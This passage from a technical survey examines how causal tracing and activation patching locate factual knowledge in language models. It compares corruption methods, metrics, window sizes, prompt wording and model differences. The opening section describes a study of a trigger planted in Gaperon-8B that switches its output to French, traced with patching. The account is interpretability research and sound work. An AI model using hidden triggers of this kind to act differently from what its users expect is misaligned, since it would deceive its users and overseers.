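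Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested two kinds of corruption in a larger and newer model, the 8-billion-weight Gaperon-8B. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a particular sequence of three Latin words. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted this trigger with noise and with common English words such as "the" and "of". Under noise, the model wrote degenerate text in six of the ten cases they inspected, including repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. The noise replaced the embeddings instead of being added to them, and it had only one standard deviation, so its size was normal for an embedding. Oversized vectors alone therefore can't explain the strange output.

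They then ran both corruptions on the same 30 prompts and restored the hidden state at the end of the trigger. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the recovered share of the preference for French differed between the two corruptions by at most about three percentage points. At layer 3, it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. Differences in scale can't explain this, because the common words produced a wider gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which by itself would lower the percentage. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to read the trigger positions, where noise leaves only meaningless vectors.

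In this experiment, noise hid an early layer's contribution, whereas in the factual traces it produced the higher peak. The circuit's broad outline was the same with both kinds of corruption. However, the study concerns a planted trigger, and replacing Latin words with "the" and "of" is a less closely matched substitution than replacing one landmark with another.

None of this shows that the original factual traces are wrong. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated, although they think noise could conceivably produce unreliable or illusory results. They call their evidence about disrupted mechanisms tentative, and it comes from the name task, not from factual recall.

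Replacing tokens can also give a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems and a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem, either by adding noise or by replacing them with other random numbers, and restored single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated under replacement. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So no general correction would convert one method's results into the other's.

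### What a replacement leaves in place

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only if no similar subject of the same token length exists. Some researchers outside factual recall have also moved toward token replacement. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, uses averages and replaced tokens because noise and zero ablation take the model outside its normal range.

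Replacing the subject, however, tests for a narrower range of information than adding noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, and both prompts call for a city. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, patching misses any component that supplies only what the two prompts share, and can find only those that help distinguish Paris from Rome. Noise removes the shared properties too, and restoring them may raise the probability of "Paris" along with that of other European capitals. A peak under noise can therefore include layers that identify the kind of subject but don't store its location.

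The weak peak under replacement therefore has two possible explanations. The middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL may mainly supply general information about the subject, which replacement leaves in place, or noise may have exaggerated their role by disturbing the rest of the model. Zhang and Nanda's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but a series of replacements that have less and less in common with the original subject could help. Researchers could replace the Eiffel Tower with a landmark in another French city, then with one on another continent, and then with a person or a company. The middle layers' effect should grow across this series if they supply general information, but stay small if only the noise made them look important.

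The result depends on which token is corrupted as well as what replaces it. In the name task, when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers, whether they used noise or replacement. When they corrupted the first "Mary" and "John" instead, most combinations of method and metric found all three. They reason that corrupting the repeated name finds components that carry information about which of the two names is the answer, while corrupting the first two names finds components that carry information about what the names are. Name movers copy the name itself, so they show up clearly only when the name changes. In a factual prompt, an experimenter could similarly corrupt "is in the city of" instead of the subject. Corrupting only the subject may miss components that process the relation.

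### Whether a corrupted run stays corrupted

Causal tracing treats the corrupted run as a baseline that lacks the information about the subject. But language models can often work around damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, then asked questions whose right answers stayed the same. The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage increased.

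The researchers used activation patching to see where the damage mattered. In early layers, restoring the damaged positions had the most effect. In later layers, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and in the end almost all of the effect was at the last token. They found the same shift in a small ten-layer transformer they had trained only on intact number sequences. In its first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one, but by the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had more effect.

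This resembles the shift in a causal trace from the subject tokens to the last token of the prompt. But the small model had no MLP layers, and its task was to continue a number sequence, not to recall facts. The shift alone is therefore poor evidence that a model looks up a stored fact at the subject. It may just reflect how attention carries information to the position where the model makes its prediction. Evidence for a lookup has to be more specific, such as Meng and colleagues' experiments on the MLP outputs.

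If later layers also rebuild part of the missing information, a trace will understate the importance of the activations that normally carry it, because restoring them adds little. It is unclear how much this happens in factual traces. Garg and Beck protected the answer choices, or the part of a passage that contained the answer, so their models had intact text from which to rebuild the missing information. In a factual trace that adds noise to "The Space Needle", the remaining words, "is in the city of", don't indicate which city.

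The noisy embeddings may still contain information about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, an embedding has 1,600 numbers, and two unrelated vectors of that length typically have a correlation of about 0.025, positive or negative. A noisy embedding that has a correlation of 0.32 with the original is therefore still recognisable in principle. Real embeddings don't fully fit the assumptions behind this calculation, but it suggests that the usual noise mostly prevents the model from recovering the subject instead of deleting the information about it. The amount of damage would then depend on how well the model can recover the subject from noisy embeddings.

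Training can change how well a model tolerates corruption. Garg and Beck trained their ten-layer model further on sequences with half of the positions corrupted. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted, and the model lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences. They corrupted whole tokens rather than embeddings, but if tolerance to embedding noise varies in the same way, noise of three standard deviations may not be an equivalent intervention in two different models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the damage from noise varied widely between the models it traced, so it expresses each effect as a share of the damage. This makes the effect sizes comparable, but it can't show whether the noise left each model equally able to process the rest of the prompt.

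## How the metric and the number of patched layers change the result

After restoring an activation, the experimenter needs a metric for the change in the model's output. Causal traces usually report how far the probability of the right answer rises, while many studies of circuits report a logit difference. The two metrics can rank the same sites differently. The number of patched layers also matters, since each value in the MLP traces of GPT-2 XL described so far combines five or ten layers.

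### Three metrics

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{z(x)}}{\sum_y e^{z(y)}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

Let *r* be the right answer and *r′* a particular wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda compare three ways to measure the patching effect. The first is the gain in probability, which is also the indirect effect in Meng and colleagues' traces:

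$$P_{\text{patched}}(r)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

The logit difference is LD = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*r′*). Researchers usually divide its change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the model's preference on the clean prompt, but the score can also fall below 0 or above 1.

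KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. The patching effect is the part of the divergence from the clean run that the patch removes:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(x)}{P(x)}$$

$$D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}})-D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

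KL divergence measures differences across the whole output, including words unrelated to the fact. It also counts overshooting as an error. If the right answer had a probability of 27% in the clean run, a patch that raised it to 90% would score very well by probability but not by KL divergence.

Researchers can also divide the gain in probability by the total effect, but the result depends on whether they divide before or after averaging across facts. Suppose a patch restores 9 of 90 lost percentage points for one fact and 9 of 10 for another. Averaging the two shares gives 50%, but dividing the total points restored by the total points lost gives 18%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* averages the shares. When it compares models at equal confidence, it leaves out facts with a clean probability below 10% because the ratio becomes unstable.

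A small denominator can create a peak. For arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues devised a metric that divides the gain in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. By this measure, a rise from 0.01% to 1% counts as 99, and a rise from 10% to 50% counts as 4. The metric also has a second term for the wrong answer, which usually matters less. When Zhang and Nanda applied the metric to GPT-J with token replacement, they found an extremely pronounced peak, which they attribute to the tiny denominator.

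### Why probability and logits can rank sites differently

If a patch adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and changes nothing else, it multiplies the odds of that answer by *e*², or about 7.4. The gain in probability depends on where the answer started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 30% | 76.0% | 46.0 |
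| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 |

Measuring effects in probabilities instead of logits can reverse the ranking of two sites when researchers average over facts. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.1% for one fact and to 30% for another. Site A adds 3 logits for the first fact and none for the second, while site B adds 2 logits for the second and none for the first. Site A has the larger average effect in logits (1.5 against 1.0), but site B has the larger average effect in probability (23 points against 0.9). A trace averaged in probabilities therefore mostly reflects the facts that the noise left at a middling probability.

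Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree. The logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component can easily raise a logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on everything else in the run. But researchers often want to explain whether the model gets the answer right, which logits don't measure directly. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a proposed circuit but advise against it for finding one, since many components contribute without changing the answer on their own.

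One example of how the metrics differ uses GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference showed up as a jump in probability, which then levelled off. The rank of the right answer had already changed around layer 15. A reader could therefore place the decisive step at either layer, depending on the metric.

The choice of metric also changes which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token position in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, using their 145 pairs of factual prompts. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

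| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when measured by probability. With logit difference, it is only slightly ahead under replacement and falls behind the middle tokens under noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J. The totals include the first few layers, which have large effects in GPT-2 on any task, so the ratios compare tokens but don't isolate the middle-layer peak.

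The shape of the probability curve may explain part of the gap. If the starting probability is 1%, a patch that adds 3 logits raises it by 15.9 points, and one that adds 1 logit raises it by 1.7 points. A site with three times the effect in logits therefore looks more than nine times as important when the effect is measured in probability.

Another possible reason is that the last subject token supplies information that favours many answers at once. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" and "Rome" 2% each, other cities 6% together, and words that aren't cities the remaining 90%. If a patch adds 2 to the logit of every city, "Paris" rises from 2% to 9%, but the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" doesn't change. The patch therefore helps the model recall the fact if recall is measured by probability, but has no effect if it is measured by logit difference. Both results are correct,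 but only the logit difference isolates the choice between the two cities.

### Components that lower the right answer

Some components make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads called negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, do this on the indirect object identification task. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so 11.10 is the eleventh head of the last layer.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they replaced the repeated name, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A probability can't go below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, so they missed head 11.10, which scored −0.022. When they used noise instead, the right name's probability in the corrupted run was 0.13, and they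 detected both negative heads by probability.

Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the right name to 0.0005. Probability no longer detected either negative head, but logit difference still detected both. KL divergence was also unreliable, detecting both heads when they corrupted the repeated name but neither when they corrupted the first two names.

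The same floor applies to facts. In the Space Needle example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.1%, so no restored activation could reduce it by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A trace measured in probabilities can therefore show what helps the model recall such a fact, but it can barely show what hinders recall. Negative effects can appear when more probability remains, as Meng and colleagues found in GPT-NeoX, where hidden states before the last subject token had negative effects on average.

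### What a logit difference depends on

A logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, often called a foil. With token replacement, the foil is the answer to the corrupted prompt. Adding noise doesn't produce a foil, so the experimenter has to pick one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* uses the false answers that the CounterFact dataset provides for editing experiments. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan".

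A component that encodes only that the road is in the United States, not which state it is in, could raise "Virginia" above "Milan" but not above "Kentucky". An experiment can therefore find such a component with "Milan" as the foil but would probably miss it with "Kentucky". The study used one foil for each fact and lists this among its limitations.

A logit difference can also rise because the patch lowered the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, since a patch that only damages the model will then look helpful. On Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, replacement exactly reverses the average logit difference, so a patch that removed any preference between the two answers would score 50% on the normalized scale without restoring any knowledge of the fact. The same patch would score 0% if the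 corruption were noise that had already erased the preference.

The mixture-of-experts study checked for this problem. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 at the last token of the prompt. The logit difference rose by an average of 0.463 over 128 test facts, with 0.394 coming from a higher logit for the right answer and 0.069 from a lower logit for the foil.

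Even this division isn't conclusive, because a patch that raised every logit equally would raise the right answer's logit without making that answer more likely. Probability and rank are more helpful. The right answer's probability rose for 67.2% of the facts, and its rank improved for 65.6%. But it never became the model's top choice, so measured by accuracy, the expert would have had no effect.

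### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues turned to window patching because patching single MLP or attention layers had little effect, which they took to mean that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. The value they plotted at layer *l* is the joint effect of patching layers *l* − 4 to *l* + 5.

A joint effect need not equal the sum of the separate effects. For two components A and B,

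$$E(A,B)=E(A)+E(B)+I(A,B)$$

where *E* is the effect of restoring and *I* is the interaction. In the toy circuits described earlier, the interaction is +1 if the answer needs both components and −1 if either one suffices. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version of this equation for corrupting components, with a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more. A window of ten layers has 1,013 such subsets.

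Interactions between heads can be large in real models. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the name task, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell further, by 4.75, when they corrupted only the 26 heads in the known circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven heads together did almost twice the damage expected from their separate effects.

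Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, both one layer at a time and in windows of neighbouring layers. They compared the effect of restoring each window with the sum of its single-layer effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original traces, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other combinations of metric, corruption and window size, it was typically at least 20% higher than the peak sum. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

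Some of this excess could come from the probability scale. Suppose ten layers each independently add 0.3 logits to an answer that starts at 1% probability. Restoring them one at a time gains about 0.35 percentage points each, or 3.5 in total, while restoring them together adds 3 logits and gains 15.9 points. The probability scale can't explain all of the excess, since Zhang and Nanda also found one when they used logit difference.

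Two other causes may explain why the result depends on the number of restored layers. When the experimenter restores only layer 15, layer 16 still computes its output from a partly corrupted hidden state. Restoring both layers prevents corrupted information from passing between them. The layers may also jointly perform a computation that no single layer can perform.

Double counting has the opposite effect. If restoring layer 15 also repairs layer 16's output, the separate effect of layer 15 already includes part of layer 16's effect, and adding the two counts that part twice. The measured excess is what remains after this double counting.

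A ten-layer peak is much taller than a single-layer one mainly because it sums the effects of ten layers. If those effects are equal, the sum is ten times the effect of one layer, and interaction between the layers multiplies it by only about 1.6. Patching a window of layers also widens the peak. If only layer 15 mattered, every ten-layer window containing it would show the effect, and the trace would be high from layer 10 to layer 19.

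Window patching is still useful when a fact needs several layers together. Restoring those layers one at a time will miss the effect, as in the AND circuit, but restoring them as a window will find it. The result then applies only to the window as a whole. For example, we can't tell from Meng and colleagues' peak at layer 17 whether all ten layers in its window are needed or only some of them, and which ones. Finding out requires a search over sets of layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small, as they are in GPT-2 XL.

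Window size can also move the peak for an individual fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using windows of different sizes. The effects grew with window size. With smaller windows, more facts had their peak near the first or last layer. Hase and colleagues attribute this mainly to the edges of the network, where windows are cut off. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 restores only about half as many. Large windows therefore favour layer 5 over layers 1 to 4, even if all of these layers contribute equally.

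Recent work still uses wide windows. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* restores ten of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers at a time, again because single layers have little effect. The mixture-of-experts study found clear effects from single layers, but it restored them at the last token of the prompt, not at the subject. Its ranking of layers also varied between sets of facts. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the largest effect on the facts used to choose a layer, but layer 21 had a slightly larger effect than layer 19 on the test facts (0.496 logits against 0.457).

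### Findings that hold under more than one metric

Zhang and Nanda found the same main results about layers in GPT-2 XL whether they measured probability or logit difference. Adding noise to the subject tokens gave different results from replacing them, and patching single layers produced a weak peak or none. The claim that the last subject token matters much more than the other subject tokens is less secure, because it depends on measuring probability.

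Strong positive effects tend to show up whichever metric is used. When the repeated name was replaced in the name task, the same five helpful heads stood out under all three metrics, and the results differed only for head 11.10. Sun and colleagues compared KL divergence with their measure of an internal signal for an instruction in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures gave nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons, though the researchers judged this by eye, on one task about writing in capital letters.

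For facts in newer models, the best evidence comes from two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared causal traces, scored by probability, with two methods scored by log-probability. One set the MLP outputs of ten layers at the last subject token to zero, and the other used gradients to estimate each layer's influence. Both ranked the layers much as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, and all three methods pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers. In both models, the traces peaked in the same region for high-confidence and low-confidence facts, but the peaks were higher for high-confidence facts.

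These correlations probably overstate the agreement about individual layers. The study combined the gradient scores over the same ten-layer windows before comparing them, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, which smooths all the curves. The correlations therefore support agreement only about a broad region of the network, which is the most a ten-layer window can identify.

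## How wording, choice of facts and choice of model change the result

After choosing a corruption, a metric and a window size, researchers still have to choose the prompts and the model. If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should produce the same peak. The average trace over many facts should also resemble the traces for most of them. To count as a finding about language models in general, a result from GPT-2 XL should hold in other models too.

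### Rephrasing the prompt

*KnowledgeDebugger* tested several wordings of two facts in GPT-2 XL, using only prompts that the model completes with the right city:

| Prompt | Tracing peak |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
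| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |

These are a few selected examples rather than a systematic test. The paper reports similar results for other facts, whose peaks tended to fall in the same region but did not reliably identify a single layer.

The three Eiffel Tower peaks are closer together than they look if the traces restore ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues' did, because windows centred on layers 12, 16 and 20 would all contain layers 16 and 17. A small change can also move a peak a long way when the curve is nearly flat. If restoring layer 14 recovers 30% of the lost probability and restoring layer 18 recovers 29%, a two-point drop at layer 14 or a two-point rise at layer 18 moves the peak by four layers. New random noise could cause that change even if the wording stayed the same, so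 the same prompt would have to be traced repeatedly to measure how much of the movement comes from the wording.

Some of the prompts also differ slightly in the answers they allow. "In the city of" requires a city, but "the most iconic structure in" could also be followed by "France" or "the world". Other words in the prompt can suggest the answer too. In the two prompts that end in "downtown", the logit lens already ranked "Seattle" among the ten likeliest words at layer 2 or 3, long before the tracing peak. This did not happen when "downtown" came earlier in the sentence, and the paper suggests that the model matches "downtown" directly with "Seattle". Adding noise to "Space Needle" leaves that clue in place, so the trace provides little information about it.

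### Neurons that change with the question

Even if a fact stays in the same layer when the wording changes, different wordings could use different parts of that layer. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for this among neurons, the individual numbers between the two weight matrices of an MLP layer. They used three attribution methods rather than causal tracing. These methods estimate from gradients how much each neuron contributes to the answer. Researchers call the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons, on the theory that a few neurons store the fact.

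If the theory is right, different wordings of a fact should lead to the same neurons. For each fact, the researchers computed a consistency score:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

Suppose three wordings lead to the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, b, f}. Two of the six neurons (a and b) appear more than once, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score would count only a, which appears in all three sets. The researchers chose the lenient version so that an occasional error by the attribution method would not make a fact look inconsistent.

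They then called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. They tried both a fixed threshold and one that an algorithm chose to separate high scores from low ones. The shares of facts that all three attribution methods marked as inconsistent were:

| Model | Fixed threshold | Automatic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 70% |

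Inconsistency seems to increase in newer models with the fixed threshold, but the two Llama models are level with the automatic one. The scores are more informative than the shares of inconsistent facts. Inconsistent facts averaged only 0.03 or 0.04, and even the facts that passed the fixed threshold averaged between 0.16 and 0.25, so most neurons appeared for only one wording in both groups.

To check whether the low overlap was due to unreliable attribution methods, Chen, Cao and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero and tested whether the model also lost the answer to the other wordings. For inconsistent facts in GPT-2, the erasure scored 0.50 on the original wording and 0.09 on the others. For consistent facts, it scored 0.55 and 0.47. Llama 3 showed the same contrast, with 0.34 and 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.28 and 0.30 for consistent ones. So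 the neurons did matter for the wording used to find them, but for many facts they had little effect on the other wordings.

Erasing the neurons for all wordings together worked better on inconsistent facts, but it also roughly tripled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, in GPT-2 and doubled it in Llama 3. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general damage to the models rather than the loss of one fact.

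The researchers propose that knowledge neurons correspond to a particular question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the neurons each question needs. They call this query localization. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a question, the activations of that question's neurons fell, while those of neurons for other wordings hardly changed. This fits their account but isn't a strong test of it, because attention brings in the information these neurons respond to. Weakening it should reduce their activations whether or not attention selects them.

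Two wordings could use different neurons in layer 17 and still produce the same causal tracing peak there, so the study doesn't directly contradict causal tracing. But it undermines the inference that a fact has a single stored record because its peak stays in the same layer.

### Right answers that the model did not recall

Experiments that trace factual recall usually include only prompts that the model completes correctly, but a model can complete a prompt correctly without having learned the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it could answer "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born or just because the name sounds Swedish.

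Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated four kinds of prediction and traced 1,000 examples of each in GPT-2 XL:

| Kind of prediction | How the researchers found examples | Where restoring MLP outputs had the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, stable across wordings, about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut | Middle layers at the last subject token |
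| Heuristic | Stable across wordings, but about an invented subject, with one detectable shortcut | Several places of similar strength: early and middle layers at the subject, late layers at the last token |
| Guesswork | The right type of answer, but not stable across wordings | Late layers at the last token, with a smaller rise in the middle layers at the last subject token |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | Late layers at the last token, with no place standing out clearly |

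A prediction counted as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings. The researchers tested for three shortcuts, or heuristics: the answer might share text with the subject's name, the model might associate the name with the place, or the wording might produce the same answer with a generic subject such as "She". They measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For the heuristic examples, they used names from a fantasy name generator, since a model can't have memorized the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome".

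Only exact recall produced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had described. This partly supports their hypothesis, because the peak is strongest where the model is most likely to be recalling a fact. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of factual prediction in equal parts, the average again showed a peak in the middle layers at the last subject token, although two thirds of the examples were not exact recall. Suppose, for illustration, that a site recovers 45% of the lost probability for exact recall and 10% for the other two kinds. The average is about 22%, which could easily be the highest value in the grid even though it is far from the figure for either group.

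The data behind the original traces may well be such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and judged that the model probably relies on heuristics for 510 of them. They also found 365 about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. But their filters detect only that a shortcut is available, and the model may also know the fact.

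The four groups also differ in ways other than the source of the answer. Exact-recall prompts concern famous subjects and tend to get more confident answers, while heuristic prompts contain names the model has never encountered. Even within a group, the traces changed with the answer's probability, so confidence could explain some of the contrast between groups. Results for two Llama 2 models generally agreed with those for GPT-2 XL, but for guesswork prompts the middle layers at the last subject token had slightly more effect than the late layers at the last token.

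A model can also get an answer right by reciting memorized text. It can continue "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" because the phrase is so common, without knowing anything about encyclopedias. An informal replication of causal tracing in GPT-2 XL restored hidden states on about 40 prompts. For strings such as ".co.uk", the effect of restoring them moved from the corrupted token to the last token around layers 7 to 13. This happened around layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and around layers 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales. The sample is small, and the model was generally more confident about the stock phrases, which could affect the layers at which the move happens. Still, a dataset that mixes facts with familiar phrases may average over two different processes.

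### What an average hides

An average over many facts can peak at a layer where no single fact peaks, even if every answer came from exact recall. Suppose that restoring layers 4, 10 and 16 recovers 50%, 40% and 10% of the lost probability for one fact, and 10%, 40% and 50% for another. The averages are 30%, 40% and 30%, which peak at layer 10, although the two facts peak at layers 4 and 16.

Hase and colleagues plotted the layer where the tracing effect peaked for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. Editing methods usually change layers between 4 and 9 in this model, based on averaged traces. Many facts peaked outside that range, including in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The researchers used the largest effect at any token for each layer, so some of the later peaks may come from the end of the prompt rather than the subject.

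The peak also stands out more for some facts than for others. Hase and colleagues called a trace concentrated if no more than three other layers had at least half of the peak layer's effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts, or 11%, met this standard. However, the traces restored five layers at a time, which widens every peak. Even a fact that depended entirely on one layer would have four high values besides the peak, and so would fail the test. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that most facts are spread over many layers, and it doesn't measure how many depend on a single one. At this window size, though, at least four other layers usually have at least half of the peak's effect.

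Averages can also combine different forms of the same knowledge. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, asking for each as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. For the geometric mean, a model might have to give the formula √(ab), explain it, or calculate the mean of two particular numbers.

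| Model | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Around layers 3–5 | Around layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Around layers 7–9 | Around layers 15–16 |

In all four models, the strongest effects were at the last subject token, as in the original traces of facts. Wang and colleagues infer that a model organises the forms of a rule in different layers. But an instance requires a calculation as well as the rule, so its later peak could come from the arithmetic. The result does show that the layer identified for a rule such as the geometric mean depends on the form of question the experimenter chooses.

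### Differences between models

The large effects that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen's early attention layers seem to persist through some kinds of further training. Several Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on text from its R1 model still showed these effects, while Llama models trained on R1 text still did not. However, models within a family can differ. Early attention had a substantial effect in GPT-2 Large but not in the smaller GPT-2 models.

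Other tests by Choe and colleagues gave conflicting results about how important Qwen's attention layers are. One test followed Meng and colleagues' fixed-output experiment, holding either the attention or the MLP outputs of the most influential layers at their corrupted values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the attention outputs fixed reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP outputs. By this test, the MLP layers matter more than the attention layers, as they do in GPT-2 XL.

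The researchers suspected that information had taken another path around the attention layers. To test this, they set attention outputs at the last subject token to zero, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's 50 likeliest words were related to the subject. In the Qwen model, removing early attention now caused a large drop in this count. They consider this the more reliable test for attention, but it has the usual problems of zero ablation, and it measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, not whether it recalls a particular fact. Under this test, early attention also had an important role in Llama 3.2 3B, where restoring activations had shown no clear sign of one, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama depends partly on the test.

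Further training can also move the peak within one model. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, a paper on editing models without damaging their other abilities, traced three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They restored one hidden state at a time at the last subject token and divided the recovered probability by the lost probability:

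| Model | Usable prompts (of 100) | Tracing peak | Effect at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 52 | 11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 51 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 58 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 48 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 41 | 14 | 1.11 |

The OLMo and Llama models each have 32 layers, so layers 4 and 12 are a quarter of the network apart. Tuning hardly moved the peak in either model, but in Qwen3, which has 36 layers, it moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14.

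The effects across all layers make this look less like a move from one place to another. Before tuning, layer 14 already had an effect of 0.70. After tuning, layer 8 still had an effect of 0.81, and every layer from 8 to 17 was at about 0.70 or more. Tuning changed which part of this plateau was highest. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as highly localized storage, but high values in ten neighbouring layers don't give a precise location. They restored whole hidden states, so a wide plateau is not surprising.

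### How much of the spread is chance

An averaged trace is an estimate from a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) makes this point about circuits. Researchers want to know how important a component is across all prompts of a certain kind, but they measure it on a limited sample, and the score varies with the prompts and the corruption. According to the paper, they seldom report how uncertain the result is. The same reasoning applies to a tracing peak.

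If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *n* independent prompts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Deciding which of two layers has the larger effect means applying this formula to the difference between their effects. In the tuned OLMo 2, the effect was 0.308 at layer 12 and 0.298 at layer 11. If the difference between the two layers had a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, its standard error over 51 prompts would be 0.014, which is larger than the gap of 0.010. It would take about 400 prompts for the gap to reach two standard errors. The shift from layer 11 to layer 12 after tuning is therefore not evidence of a real change.

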